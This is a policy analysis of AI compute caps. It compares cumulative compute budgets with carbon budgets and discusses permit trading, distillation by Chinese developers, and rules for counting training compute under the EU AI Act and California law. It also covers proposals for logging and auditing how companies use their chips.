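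Other Chinese developers have built much larger models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index soon after its release, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks.

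Some Chinese companies may no longer need American chips for large training runs. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (techbuzzchina) leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible.

### Own research, borrowed methods and extra chips

Chinese developers have produced new methods of their own. Kyle Chan points to DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Z.ai, the maker of GLM, has adopted it, and Moonshot has developed another architecture for the same purpose. American researchers recognise these as innovations.

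American and Chinese developers also use each other's published work, which saves them many failed experiments. Some American companies now build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

Chinese developers have also distilled American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to a company short of compute because it pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

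In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. American officials had raised the matter in July at talks in Chengdu, where Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

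Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan's view is closer to theirs, because he thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

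The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from American models could explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. A student model learns the skills its developer asks the teacher to demonstrate, so it can do well on common tests and worse elsewhere. But a developer that aimed its own training at popular benchmarks would get a similar pattern. To find out whether distillation is the cause, somebody would have to train the same model with and without answers from American models.

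Smuggled and rented chips complicate all of these explanations, because the more of these chips Chinese developers had, the less we can learn from their progress about coping with scarcity. Kyle Chan thinks all of these factors probably contributed, but no public data separate their effects.

### Limiting some developers or all of them

Josephson expects export controls to slow progress by making it harder to discover the recipes that work best at scale, including the most important ones behind DeepSeek's V3. But DeepSeek had enough compute to develop its version of them. China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 could in principle do about 6,000 training runs of V3's size in a year. The controls therefore don't show what happens when compute for experiments is truly scarce, although individual companies may have had far too little.

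A worldwide stock cap would also limit the foreign developers whose methods and models Chinese companies have learned from. The Shanghai researchers described a similar dependence when they warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation have to wait for breakthroughs elsewhere.

China's experience is more relevant to a national cap. Companies under such a cap can follow at a distance if another country's companies stay ahead. But if the cap limits the world's leading companies, as SB 27 would, they have nobody to follow at first, and their rivals can catch up by using the leaders' published methods and distilling their models.

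In the AI Futures Model, a leading company that loses nine-tenths of its compute slows down about sixfold. China's best models have mostly stayed within a year of the frontier, even though China has had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. But the simulated company has a fixed amount of compute and has to find its own recipes, while Chinese developers kept adding chips and could use recipes that others had found.

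## Carbon budgets as a model for a total compute budget

Climate policy is the best-known precedent for a cumulative cap. Scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide (CO2) the world can emit before it warms by 1.5 °C, and governments can in principle divide that total between countries and years. A lifetime compute budget would do the same with FLOP instead of tonnes of CO2. Some people would also borrow other parts of carbon policy, such as permits that companies can trade. But a carbon budget depends on a regular physical relationship between total emissions and warming, and there is no similar relationship for compute.

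### Why carbon has a budget

Long-term warming from CO2 is roughly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. Much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, and the surface doesn't cool noticeably when emissions stop, so a tonne emitted in 1990 and a tonne emitted in 2026 add about the same to the eventual temperature.

The median estimate is 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2, according to Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. They get from there to a budget for 1.5 °C as follows:

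- Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C over the decade 2016–2025, relative to 1850–1900.
- Other gases and particles will probably add 0.10 °C. That leaves 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C for CO2.
- 0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 Gt, counted from the middle of the decade.
- The world emitted 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up about 7 Gt more. Around 140 Gt remain.

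The published figure is 130 Gt from the start of 2026, for a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Rounding can explain the difference, since a hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 Gt. At 42 Gt of emissions a year, the budget would last a little over three years. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gives a newer estimate of 150 Gt, or less than four years of emissions.

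These numbers are quite uncertain. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the budget for an 83 percent chance at 30 Gt at the start of 2026. Forster and colleagues write that success or failure in cutting other emissions could move the estimates by around 200 Gt either way, more than the remaining budget itself. Still, a government that knew the right total could leave the timing of emissions to others.

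### The same FLOP, spent in different years

Compute would have a budget in this sense only if a FLOP added about the same capability whenever a developer used it. Suppose a treaty allows 10^27 FLOP of training over five years, and training recipes become three times as efficient each year whatever the developers do. Software efficiency S is then 1 in the first year and 3, 9, 27 and 81 in the next four.

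| When developers use the budget | Total effective compute |
|---|---:|
| All in year one | 10^27 |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP every year | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| All in year five | 8.1 × 10^28 |

All three schedules are legal and use the same number of physical FLOP. If carbon worked this way, a tonne emitted in the fifth year would warm the planet 81 times as much as a tonne emitted in the first. If recipes improved tenfold a year, the ratio would be 10,000.

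A factor of 81 also makes a large difference in capability, equal to about 70 percent of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

The example depends on recipes improving while the budget is unused, but they would hardly improve in that time if the budget covered all experiments worldwide. A budget for all R&D compute is therefore somewhat more like a carbon budget than a budget for final training runs is.

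A second problem would remain even if recipes stopped improving. Every tonne of CO2 ends up in the same atmosphere, but FLOP add up only when they go into the same model. If developers split the final-year budget into a thousand equal runs, each model gets an effective compute of 8.1 × 10^25 instead of 8.1 × 10^28. A carbon total is therefore enough to forecast warming, but a compute total leaves the strongest model's effective compute uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more. Anyone using a cumulative budget to limit capability would also need a rule about the size of runs, or would have to assume the worst case, in which one run uses the whole budget.

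Exceeding a carbon budget is also easier to correct than exceeding a compute budget, because nobody can remove a model from the world once people have copied it. A country that emits too much CO2 can in principle remove it from the air later, and Forster and colleagues consider the warming from emissions and the cooling from removals roughly symmetrical for a small overshoot.

### Weighting each FLOP by the recipe of its year

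One repair is to charge more for later FLOP. In place of a limit on physical compute, the treaty would limit

S1 × C1 + S2 × C2 + S3 × C3 + … ≤ B

where C1 is the physical compute that developers use in the first year, S1 is the software efficiency of that year, and B is the budget in effective FLOP. With B = 10^27 and threefold progress, a developer could use 10^27 physical FLOP in year one or 1.2 × 10^25 in year five. Waiting no longer helps. Since no run can cost more than the whole budget, B is also a real ceiling on effective compute, as long as the weights are right.

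Climate policy already uses weights for a similar purpose. Gases differ in how much heat they trap, so governments convert them into tonnes of CO2 equivalent, usually based on each gas's global warming potential over 100 years. By that measure, a tonne of methane counts as almost 30 tonnes of CO2. Scientists sometimes revise these factors, but methane has the same physical properties in every country, and no company can keep them secret.

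S has neither advantage. If the guess for software progress is too low, developers can overshoot the ceiling, as they can under a cap that falls on a schedule. If the weights are based on threefold progress a year but recipes actually improve tenfold, a developer who saves the budget until year five overshoots by a factor of 123.

Regulators could try to measure S instead of assuming it, but developers have become much more secretive about their recipes. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges employees to push their companies back towards that openness. An efficiency-weighted budget would discourage it, because a company that revealed a better recipe would be allowed fewer FLOP.

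It also matters whose S the law uses. Companies have the strongest reason to hide improvements if regulators weight each company's compute by its own recipe. With one average weight for the whole industry, a single company gains little by hiding, but the company with the best recipe, probably the one it is most important to restrain, gets more effective compute than the treaty was meant to allow. A cautious regulator could use the best known recipe as the weight for everybody, which would be hard on universities and small developers.

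Another option is to skip S and adjust the budget according to what models can do, as AI Futures Project proposes for its compute shares. The measure could include some private benchmarks, so that companies can't train their models for them. Climate scientists make this kind of correction every year. The budget for a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C stayed at 130 Gt after a year in which the world emitted about 42 Gt, because a new estimate of human-caused warming was lower than expected.

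An annual correction works for carbon because warming is slow, about 0.27 °C per decade. A year's delay in noticing a mistake adds a few hundredths of a degree. In AI, legal training runs could improve by a factor of three, ten or more in that time.

### Caps that fall and shares for countries

Governments usually set yearly carbon caps that fall over time rather than hand out a whole carbon budget at once. The European Union has run the largest such system since 2005. Joel Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that the EU gave out too many permits at first and the price crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent.

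A yearly compute cap could fall in the same way, but it would have to fall much faster. Europe's reductions averaged about 3 percent a year. To hold effective compute constant while recipes improve threefold a year, a cap has to fall by 67 percent a year, which would match Europe's two decades of reductions in seven months. The European scheme survived several years of excess permits because regulators had time to fix it. A compute cap that was too loose for that long might fail completely before regulators could fix it.

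Dividing the total among countries is at least as contentious for compute as for carbon. China produces 32 percent of fossil CO2 emissions, and India's are still growing quickly, with a projected rise of 4.4 percent in 2026. Any division has to weigh past emissions, present needs and future growth. AI compute is even more concentrated, with most of it in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people. The American lead would become permanent if shares were based on current use and would disappear if they were based on population.

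For the climate, these disputes are about fairness and cost, because warming depends on total emissions, whichever country produces them. With compute, the division also affects how capable the strongest model can be. If 190 countries got equal shares of 10^27 FLOP, each would have about 5 × 10^24, enough for one training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. If one country got everything, it could train a model with 190 times as much compute. An equal division would therefore act as a per-run cap, at least until countries started to pool or sell their shares.

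### Permits that developers can trade

Trading makes a carbon cap cheaper to meet. A factory that can cut emissions at low cost does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't. Total emissions stay the same, and a tonne has the same effect on the climate whichever factory emits it.

Calero considers cap-and-trade less attractive for AI because FLOP are not interchangeable. A FLOP that a frontier company uses for research doesn't carry the same risk as one that a startup uses. A related reason for caution is that models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of training compute (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). A permit for 10^24 FLOP might be used to train a video model or a language model, which could differ a lot in what they enable.

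Trading permits can also increase the danger. If a thousand small developers each hold a permit for 10^24 FLOP and sell to one large company, total compute doesn't change, but the largest possible run grows from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Calero sees compute permits as an exception to the usual case for letting prices allocate a scarce good, because the highest bidders may be the companies closest to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A per-run cap would make trading less of a problem, as would making small developers' permits invalid for large runs.

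Christoph, an economist and a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a version in February 2026 that tries to account for unequal risk. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute for those runs in each period and auction permits. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer. The stronger a developer's safeguards, the fewer permits it would need per FLOP. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and some of the auction revenue would pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them.

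The multiplier gives companies a direct financial reason to spend on safety, which a plain cap doesn't. But it also means that a fixed number of permits no longer limits total compute to a fixed amount. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 10^27 FLOP would cover 2 × 10^27. A regulator would have to allow for this increase, though at r = 3 it is equivalent to less than eight months of software progress.

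In principle, the same multiplier could include software efficiency, so that developers with better recipes would need more permits. Christoph doesn't suggest this, and the proposal doesn't adjust for improving recipes in any other way. Timing is also a difficulty, because a developer needs its permits before the run starts, when evaluators can examine its safeguards and previous models but not the model it is about to train.

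Christoph acknowledges several limits. He writes that "Compute is not harm", and permits would need evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses alongside them. Developers might also split their work into pieces below the threshold. The reliance on random audits seems a more serious weakness if the aim is to prevent catastrophe. Audits and fines can keep average emissions down even if some cheating goes undetected, because each missed violation adds only a little warming. But a single missed violation involving a dangerous model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

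### Saving permits, borrowing them and moving abroad

Carbon markets often let companies bank unused permits for later years. This does little harm to the climate, since a tonne emitted later causes about the same warming, and early cuts give everyone more time. The markets are usually stricter about borrowing permits from future years, because a company that has used up its future permits may go bankrupt or lobby to have the debt forgiven.

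For compute, banking is the bigger danger. A developer that spreads its permits evenly over five years gets 2.4 × 10^28 effective FLOP in total, but if it saves them all for one run in the final year, it gets 8.1 × 10^28. A regulator could forbid banking or make old permits lose value. At r = 3, permits would have to lose two-thirds of their value every year, which is equivalent to the efficiency-weighted budget.

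If the regulator enforces repayment, borrowing from future allowances brings dangerous capabilities forward only a little and leaves the developer with much weaker models later. A developer with 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year could borrow four years' allowances and train a model with 10^27 FLOP in year one, but it would then have nothing left until year six. Without borrowing, it could reach the same effective compute with its ordinary allowance after about a year and a half of software progress. By year five, that allowance would support a run of 1.6 × 10^28 effective FLOP.

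In carbon policy, leakage is the movement of activity to places without a cap. A steel company that closes a plant in Europe and opens one elsewhere may emit as much as before, but the move takes years and the steel is expensive to ship back. An AI developer could rent chips in another country almost at once and bring the finished model home over the internet. The European Union charges importers of some goods, including steel, for the carbon released in producing them. A similar charge on models would require officials to know how much compute was used to train each one.

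Knowledge also spreads across borders, which supports carbon caps but weakens compute caps. When one country makes solar panels or electric cars cheaper, other countries can meet their carbon caps more easily. China accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles, according to Global Carbon Budget, and other countries can buy the same technology. When researchers outside a compute cap publish a better training method, everyone under the cap can train stronger models with the same FLOP.

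### When the market rewards efficiency

A January 2026 proposal for cap-and-trade in AI deliberately rewards efficiency. It is meant to reduce emissions and help universities and small companies compete, not to hold capability down. It would limit only the power that companies use for inference, because its proposers fear that a cap on all FLOP would damage research. Companies would get free allowances to give them less reason to move abroad, and they could sell or bank any they didn't use.

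The size of a company's free allowance is

past output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP a company has been using, and the benchmark is an amount of electrical power per unit of computation. Regulators could set the assistance factor above 1 to reward clean energy or below 1 to punish past violations. With a factor of 1, a company whose chips match the benchmark gets enough power to repeat all its computation. If its chips use 10 percent less power than the benchmark, it can do 11 percent more computation than before or sell the spare allowance. Total computation therefore falls only if the average company is less efficient than the benchmark, and a company that keeps growing can earn larger allowances in later years.

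The proposal includes a small economic model in support of the claim that trading reduces computation. A company chooses how many FLOP to use, x. More FLOP reduce its models' errors, which are proportional to 1 ÷ x^k, and each FLOP costs a. The company minimises errors plus costs, and the best choice is

x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

If permits have a market price b, using a FLOP also means giving up the chance to sell a permit for it. The full cost is then a + b, and the best choice becomes

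x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, for example, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 5.

The algebra is right, but it shows only the effect of the permit price b, which the model takes as given. A tax of b per FLOP would have the same effect. The company's allowance doesn't appear in the formula for x and affects only how many permits the company buys or sells. In a real market, the price depends on the number of permits. If there were too many, b could fall close to zero and the reduction would disappear, much as happened in the early years of the European scheme.

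The model also helps explain why rewarding efficiency conflicts with limiting capability. Suppose software improves, so that errors depend on effective compute S × x instead of x. With k = 1, a hundredfold rise in S leads the company to use a tenth as many FLOP, but its effective compute still rises tenfold. This would be a success for someone concerned about electricity use, but not for someone concerned about dangerous capabilities.

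The conflict arises because a carbon cap limits a by-product that nobody wants, whereas a compute cap limits an input in order to limit the product. A steelworks that makes the same steel with less carbon has solved the problem, and a carbon price rewards it. A developer that makes the same model with fewer FLOP has found a way around the cap, and if it can sell the FLOP it saved, the market pays it for doing so. Climate researchers welcome the fact that countries on every continent are cutting emissions while their economies grow. A compute cap fails if the equivalent happens in AI and capability keeps growing while compute falls.

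*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva et al., 2026) describes a rebound effect in which cheaper training and inference lead people to do more of both, so total energy use can rise. A binding cap on total FLOP would stop that kind of rebound. Efficiency gains would then go into stronger models or into serving more users with existing ones.

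So a permit market meant to limit capability would have to avoid rewarding better training recipes. It could use efficiency weights to take permits away as recipes improve, or it could ban trading and banking for frontier training. Either change would remove much of what attracts economists to carbon markets, because the companies that innovate most would no longer profit from the permit market.

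### Whose FLOP count towards the total

Carbon accounting also shows that a total depends on what is included, even when everyone agrees on the physical unit. National inventories put greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 at 45.7 Gt of CO2 equivalent, while Forster and colleagues' main method gives 56.3 Gt. Most of the 10.6 Gt difference comes from forests. Countries count extra tree growth on managed land as a removal, including growth caused by higher CO2 levels, which Forster and colleagues treat as natural.

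Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. These have fairly close equivalents for compute:

| Scope | Emissions it covers | Nearest equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own sources | FLOP on its own chips |
| 2 | Electricity it buys | FLOP on chips it rents |
| 3 | The rest of its supply chain, such as making the hardware | FLOP that others spent on models and data it builds on |

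A company could easily avoid a budget limited to the first row by renting compute. Calero's rule for R&D compute is broader and would count any compute or paid model access that the company controls and that benefits its R&D in some way. That includes paid access to somebody else's model to generate training data. The rule would probably miss an open model that the company downloads for free, even though that model could contain more useful computation than everything else the company does.

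Which activities a budget counts matters as much as which suppliers it counts. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 Amazon paper by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, collects figures on how much of a project's emissions came from the final training run. The share was 50 percent for the language model OLMo, 37 percent for BLOOM and only 4 percent for Moshi, a speech model that a new lab built from scratch. If compute followed the same proportions, a budget of 10^27 FLOP that counted only final runs would permit total use of 2 × 10^27 FLOP for projects like OLMo and 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP for projects like Moshi. New kinds of model need the most experiments, so a budget that counts only final runs leaves out the largest share of their compute.

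Electricity is a poor substitute for counting FLOP directly. At BLOOM's site, active GPU computation used 54.5 percent of the power, and idle servers used another 32 percent.

Shared models also complicate carbon accounting. If every company that builds on Llama 3 reports the full emissions from training it, the same tonnes appear thousands of times in the total. If none of them does, the total may omit those emissions. Bashir and colleagues list three possible conventions: the original developer reports everything, the original developer publishes an amount for each download or use, or each later user declares a fraction. Nobody has adopted any of them as a standard.

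For compute, the right convention depends on the type of cap. Suppose a base model took 10^26 FLOP to train and a hundred later versions each took 10^22 more. A cumulative budget should count the base model once, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. A per-run cap that covers a model's whole history should count the base model for every version, because each version benefits from that computation. Adding up those histories would give about 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times the amount actually used. A law with both kinds of cap would therefore need two sets of accounts for the same models.

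Derivatives of existing models may not add much to a global compute total. Raza and colleagues estimate that derivatives of Llama 3 took between half and three times the original's 7.7 million GPU-hours, but their stated inputs don't support this. They cite 146 documented derivatives at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each, which comes to at most 73,000 GPU-hours, or less than 1 percent of the original. Reaching even half would take at least 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be thousands of undocumented derivatives, but most probably used little compute.

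Their proposed remedy would still be useful for a cap. Each model's public page would list the chips and hours that went into it and the earlier models it came from. The scheme is voluntary and accepts rough estimates, which is reasonable for tracking environmental trends. Under a legal limit, though, a developer who wanted to hide compute could leave an earlier model off the list.

Even the end of training is hard to define, since companies keep updating models after release. Bashir and colleagues say one could either treat each update as a new model or add its emissions to the original model's. The choice doesn't affect a cumulative budget, because the FLOP count towards it either way. Under a per-run cap, however, treating each update as a new model with its own allowance would let a developer keep training the same model indefinitely without exceeding the cap.

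## What must be counted to enforce each cap

A regulator enforcing a per-run cap has to decide which computation belongs to a model. A cumulative cap requires records of what a company's chips did, and an installed-stock cap requires a count of the chips. The rules for single models are the most developed, because the European Union and California already have laws that depend on a model's training compute.

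### Which computation belongs to a model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They have to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A per-run cap would need the same calculation of training compute, though the Act itself doesn't cap anything. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases can fall under the Act.

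The Act refers to "cumulative" training compute but gives few details. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the term, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. Under this interpretation, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and any compute the same developer uses to develop it further, before or after release, adds to the same total. If a model starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts as well.

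The rule is looser when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

A cap on training runs is looser still for a model that learns from another model's outputs. The developer counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data it throws away. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. But it doesn't count the computation used to train the teacher model, even though the student benefits from that training. Generating a trillion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 takes roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP, about one forty-fifth of the computation used in V3's final training run.

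California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, much like the EU's rule. The definition doesn't mention teacher models. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered them indirectly by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its own computation cost more than $5 million.

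The Commission's Joint Research Centre also published an outside analysis, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). It proposes counting computation that directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Its example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11, so a rule that counted only weight updates would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. The same problem arises with language models that learn by generating and grading their own answers.

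The table compares these rules with Aguirre's proposed definition, which counts any computation that could have changed the finished model.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Earlier models combined into a new one | All count | Usually only the largest counts | All count |
| Generating private, reusable training data | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
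| Training the teacher model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count | Don't count |

If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the total is 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 10^25 under Erben and colleagues' rule. Erben and colleagues chose the lower figure because combining models usually adds less capability than the summed compute would suggest. They would also leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because auditors can hardly tell such data from human writing and because a company that generates its own data shouldn't be worse off than one that buys it.

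These are reasonable choices for a law that only triggers duties, because the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as risky. A cap would need a similar backstop or a counting rule closer to Aguirre's, which is harder to apply because a developer may not know how much compute went into someone else's teacher model.

### How well the total tracks capability

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Training compute was then a fairly reliable guide to a model's capability. Distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training have since made it less reliable.

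Erben and colleagues report that one stage of post-training for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and that post-training for DeepSeek-R1 took about 20 percent of the total. Small amounts of compute can matter too. In one experiment, specialised training with about 2 percent of the original compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent.

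They conclude that a threshold should pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time rather than track a fixed level of capability. They suggest raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators don't have to examine too many older models. A cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall as software improves.

Measurement errors matter less. Across 23 models, estimates based on chip use and estimates based on the model's size and training data differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, and at r = 3, software progress raises what a fixed number of FLOP can achieve by 30 percent in about three months.

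### Five runs at the limit

Suppose the law caps each run at 10^24 FLOP. A developer trains a model up to the limit, then continues training the same weights in four more runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

| Run | FLOP if each run counts singly | FLOP if the lineage counts as one model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |

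If each run counts singly, all five are legal. If the lineage counts as one model, the second run already breaks the cap.

How much the developer gains depends on the time between runs. Assume that recipes improve threefold a year and that each run adds its full effective compute to the model. With one run a year, the final model has an effective compute of 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP, while a fresh run in the fifth year would have 8.1 × 10^25. The four earlier runs add only about half as much again, because they used older recipes. With one run a month, the final model has about four times the effective compute of a fresh run. A run at this limit costs only about a million dollars, so a rich company could afford hundreds. Without lineage counting, a cap on each run would hardly limit the compute that goes into one model.

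The EU's one-third rule would work badly here. If a different company carried out each run, the second and third companies would add 100 and 50 percent to the existing compute total, and both would take on a developer's duties. The fourth and fifth would not, because they would add exactly a third and a quarter. A cap would have to count all the compute used to train the weights, regardless of who owns them.

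Lineage counting would also forbid any further training of models that are already over the limit, even small repairs. MIRI's draft avoids this by giving older models a separate allowance for post-training.

### Logging what a company's chips do

A cap on R&D compute covers much that a per-run total leaves out. The European Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments from that total because they improve a model only through what people learn from them. Researchers find better training recipes through that learning, so an R&D cap has to count the compute used for this work.

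CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies track their own compute in detail but have no generally accepted standard for doing so. Financial accounts, by contrast, follow shared principles, so an auditor can compare two companies.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips requires verified disclosures of how companies use their compute. This includes limits that don't mention compute, such as a waiting period before a company may use a new model in its own research. Nobody could check that the company was observing the waiting period without knowing how it was using its chips.

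The most detailed proposal comes from Larsen and Dean. It has four steps:

- **Log.** The company records every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours and the person or account responsible. Depending on the job, it also records the code, the data, the model and the conversation.
- **Classify.** AI classifiers and human reviewers decide whether each job contributes to capabilities. The company converts chip-hours into a common unit and estimates how much capacity was idle.
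- **Disclose.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error.
- **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The proposal includes two illustrative disclosures, one for a company without limits and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Without limits | After reallocation |
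|---|---:|---:|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. Suppose 1 percent of the compute used by those projects went to capabilities research. A single sample would include such a project only about a quarter of the time, but a year of fortnightly samples would include about eight on average. The method should therefore catch persistent misreporting, provided that the descriptions are honest enough for an auditor to recognise the problem.

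How honestly developers report depends partly on the penalty for lying. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move it as soon as possible into financial reports or a new law, where a false statement would have more serious consequences.

### Synthetic data and AI agents

Classification is the hardest step. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely and that there are many edge cases.

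A company that generates training data for its own models is clearly doing capabilities work. A conversation with a customer is harder to classify, because the company may decide to train on it later. The log therefore records whether the output feeds into training. If the company decides months later to train on a conversation, it would have to correct a report it has already published. Data bought from another firm is also a problem, because the computation used to produce it never appears in the company's log. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies state explicitly that they aren't relying on outside compute in this way.

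Internal AI agents are hard to count because the same agent might repair billing software in the morning and design a training experiment in the afternoon. The proposed log links each agent to the research jobs it starts, and each job to the agent that started it. This works well when the agent launches an experiment, but less well when it only gives a researcher advice, because no later job shows what the advice was for. Some users also have agreements that the company will keep no record of their conversations, so an auditor would see the model and the number of tokens but not the content.

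Larsen and Dean's broad definition leaves less to argue about, but a project that makes a model both safer and more capable would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same allowance.

### How much error a cap can tolerate

Larsen and Dean don't think the four basic steps are robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error around 6 percent even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. The 6 percent figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and nobody has measured the error in a working one.

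If the 6 percent error is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the law allowed. When total compute grows threefold a year, that excess equals less than four months of growth. A share cap could tolerate this, but under the 5 percent allowance for capabilities in AI Futures Project's stricter plan, the same error would let a company do more than twice the permitted research.

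Under a low per-run cap, auditors can leave far less compute unaccounted for. On MIRI's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million hours in a month. If auditors can't account for 6 percent of those hours, the missing hours are enough for 15 such runs. To rule out even one run, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent. As recipes improve, the number of hours they can miss shrinks by a factor of r each year.

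*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar form of accounting for treaties between rivals. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, for example by repeating some of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Measuring only outside signs such as power use would be less intrusive, but inspectors probably wouldn't learn enough about what the chips were doing.

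Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips, which would reduce the need to examine each job. In one design, groups of 128 chips have fast internal connections but a very slow link to the outside. The link can carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger flow of data that training across groups requires. Groups of 128 would be too big to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, because one group of H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP by itself in about three months.

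Most of these tools aren't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview from December by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty signed today would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

### Registers of chips

Inspectors enforcing a cap on installed chips need to know how many chips there are, where they are and how fast they run. They don't need to know what the chips are doing, which is the cap's main practical advantage.

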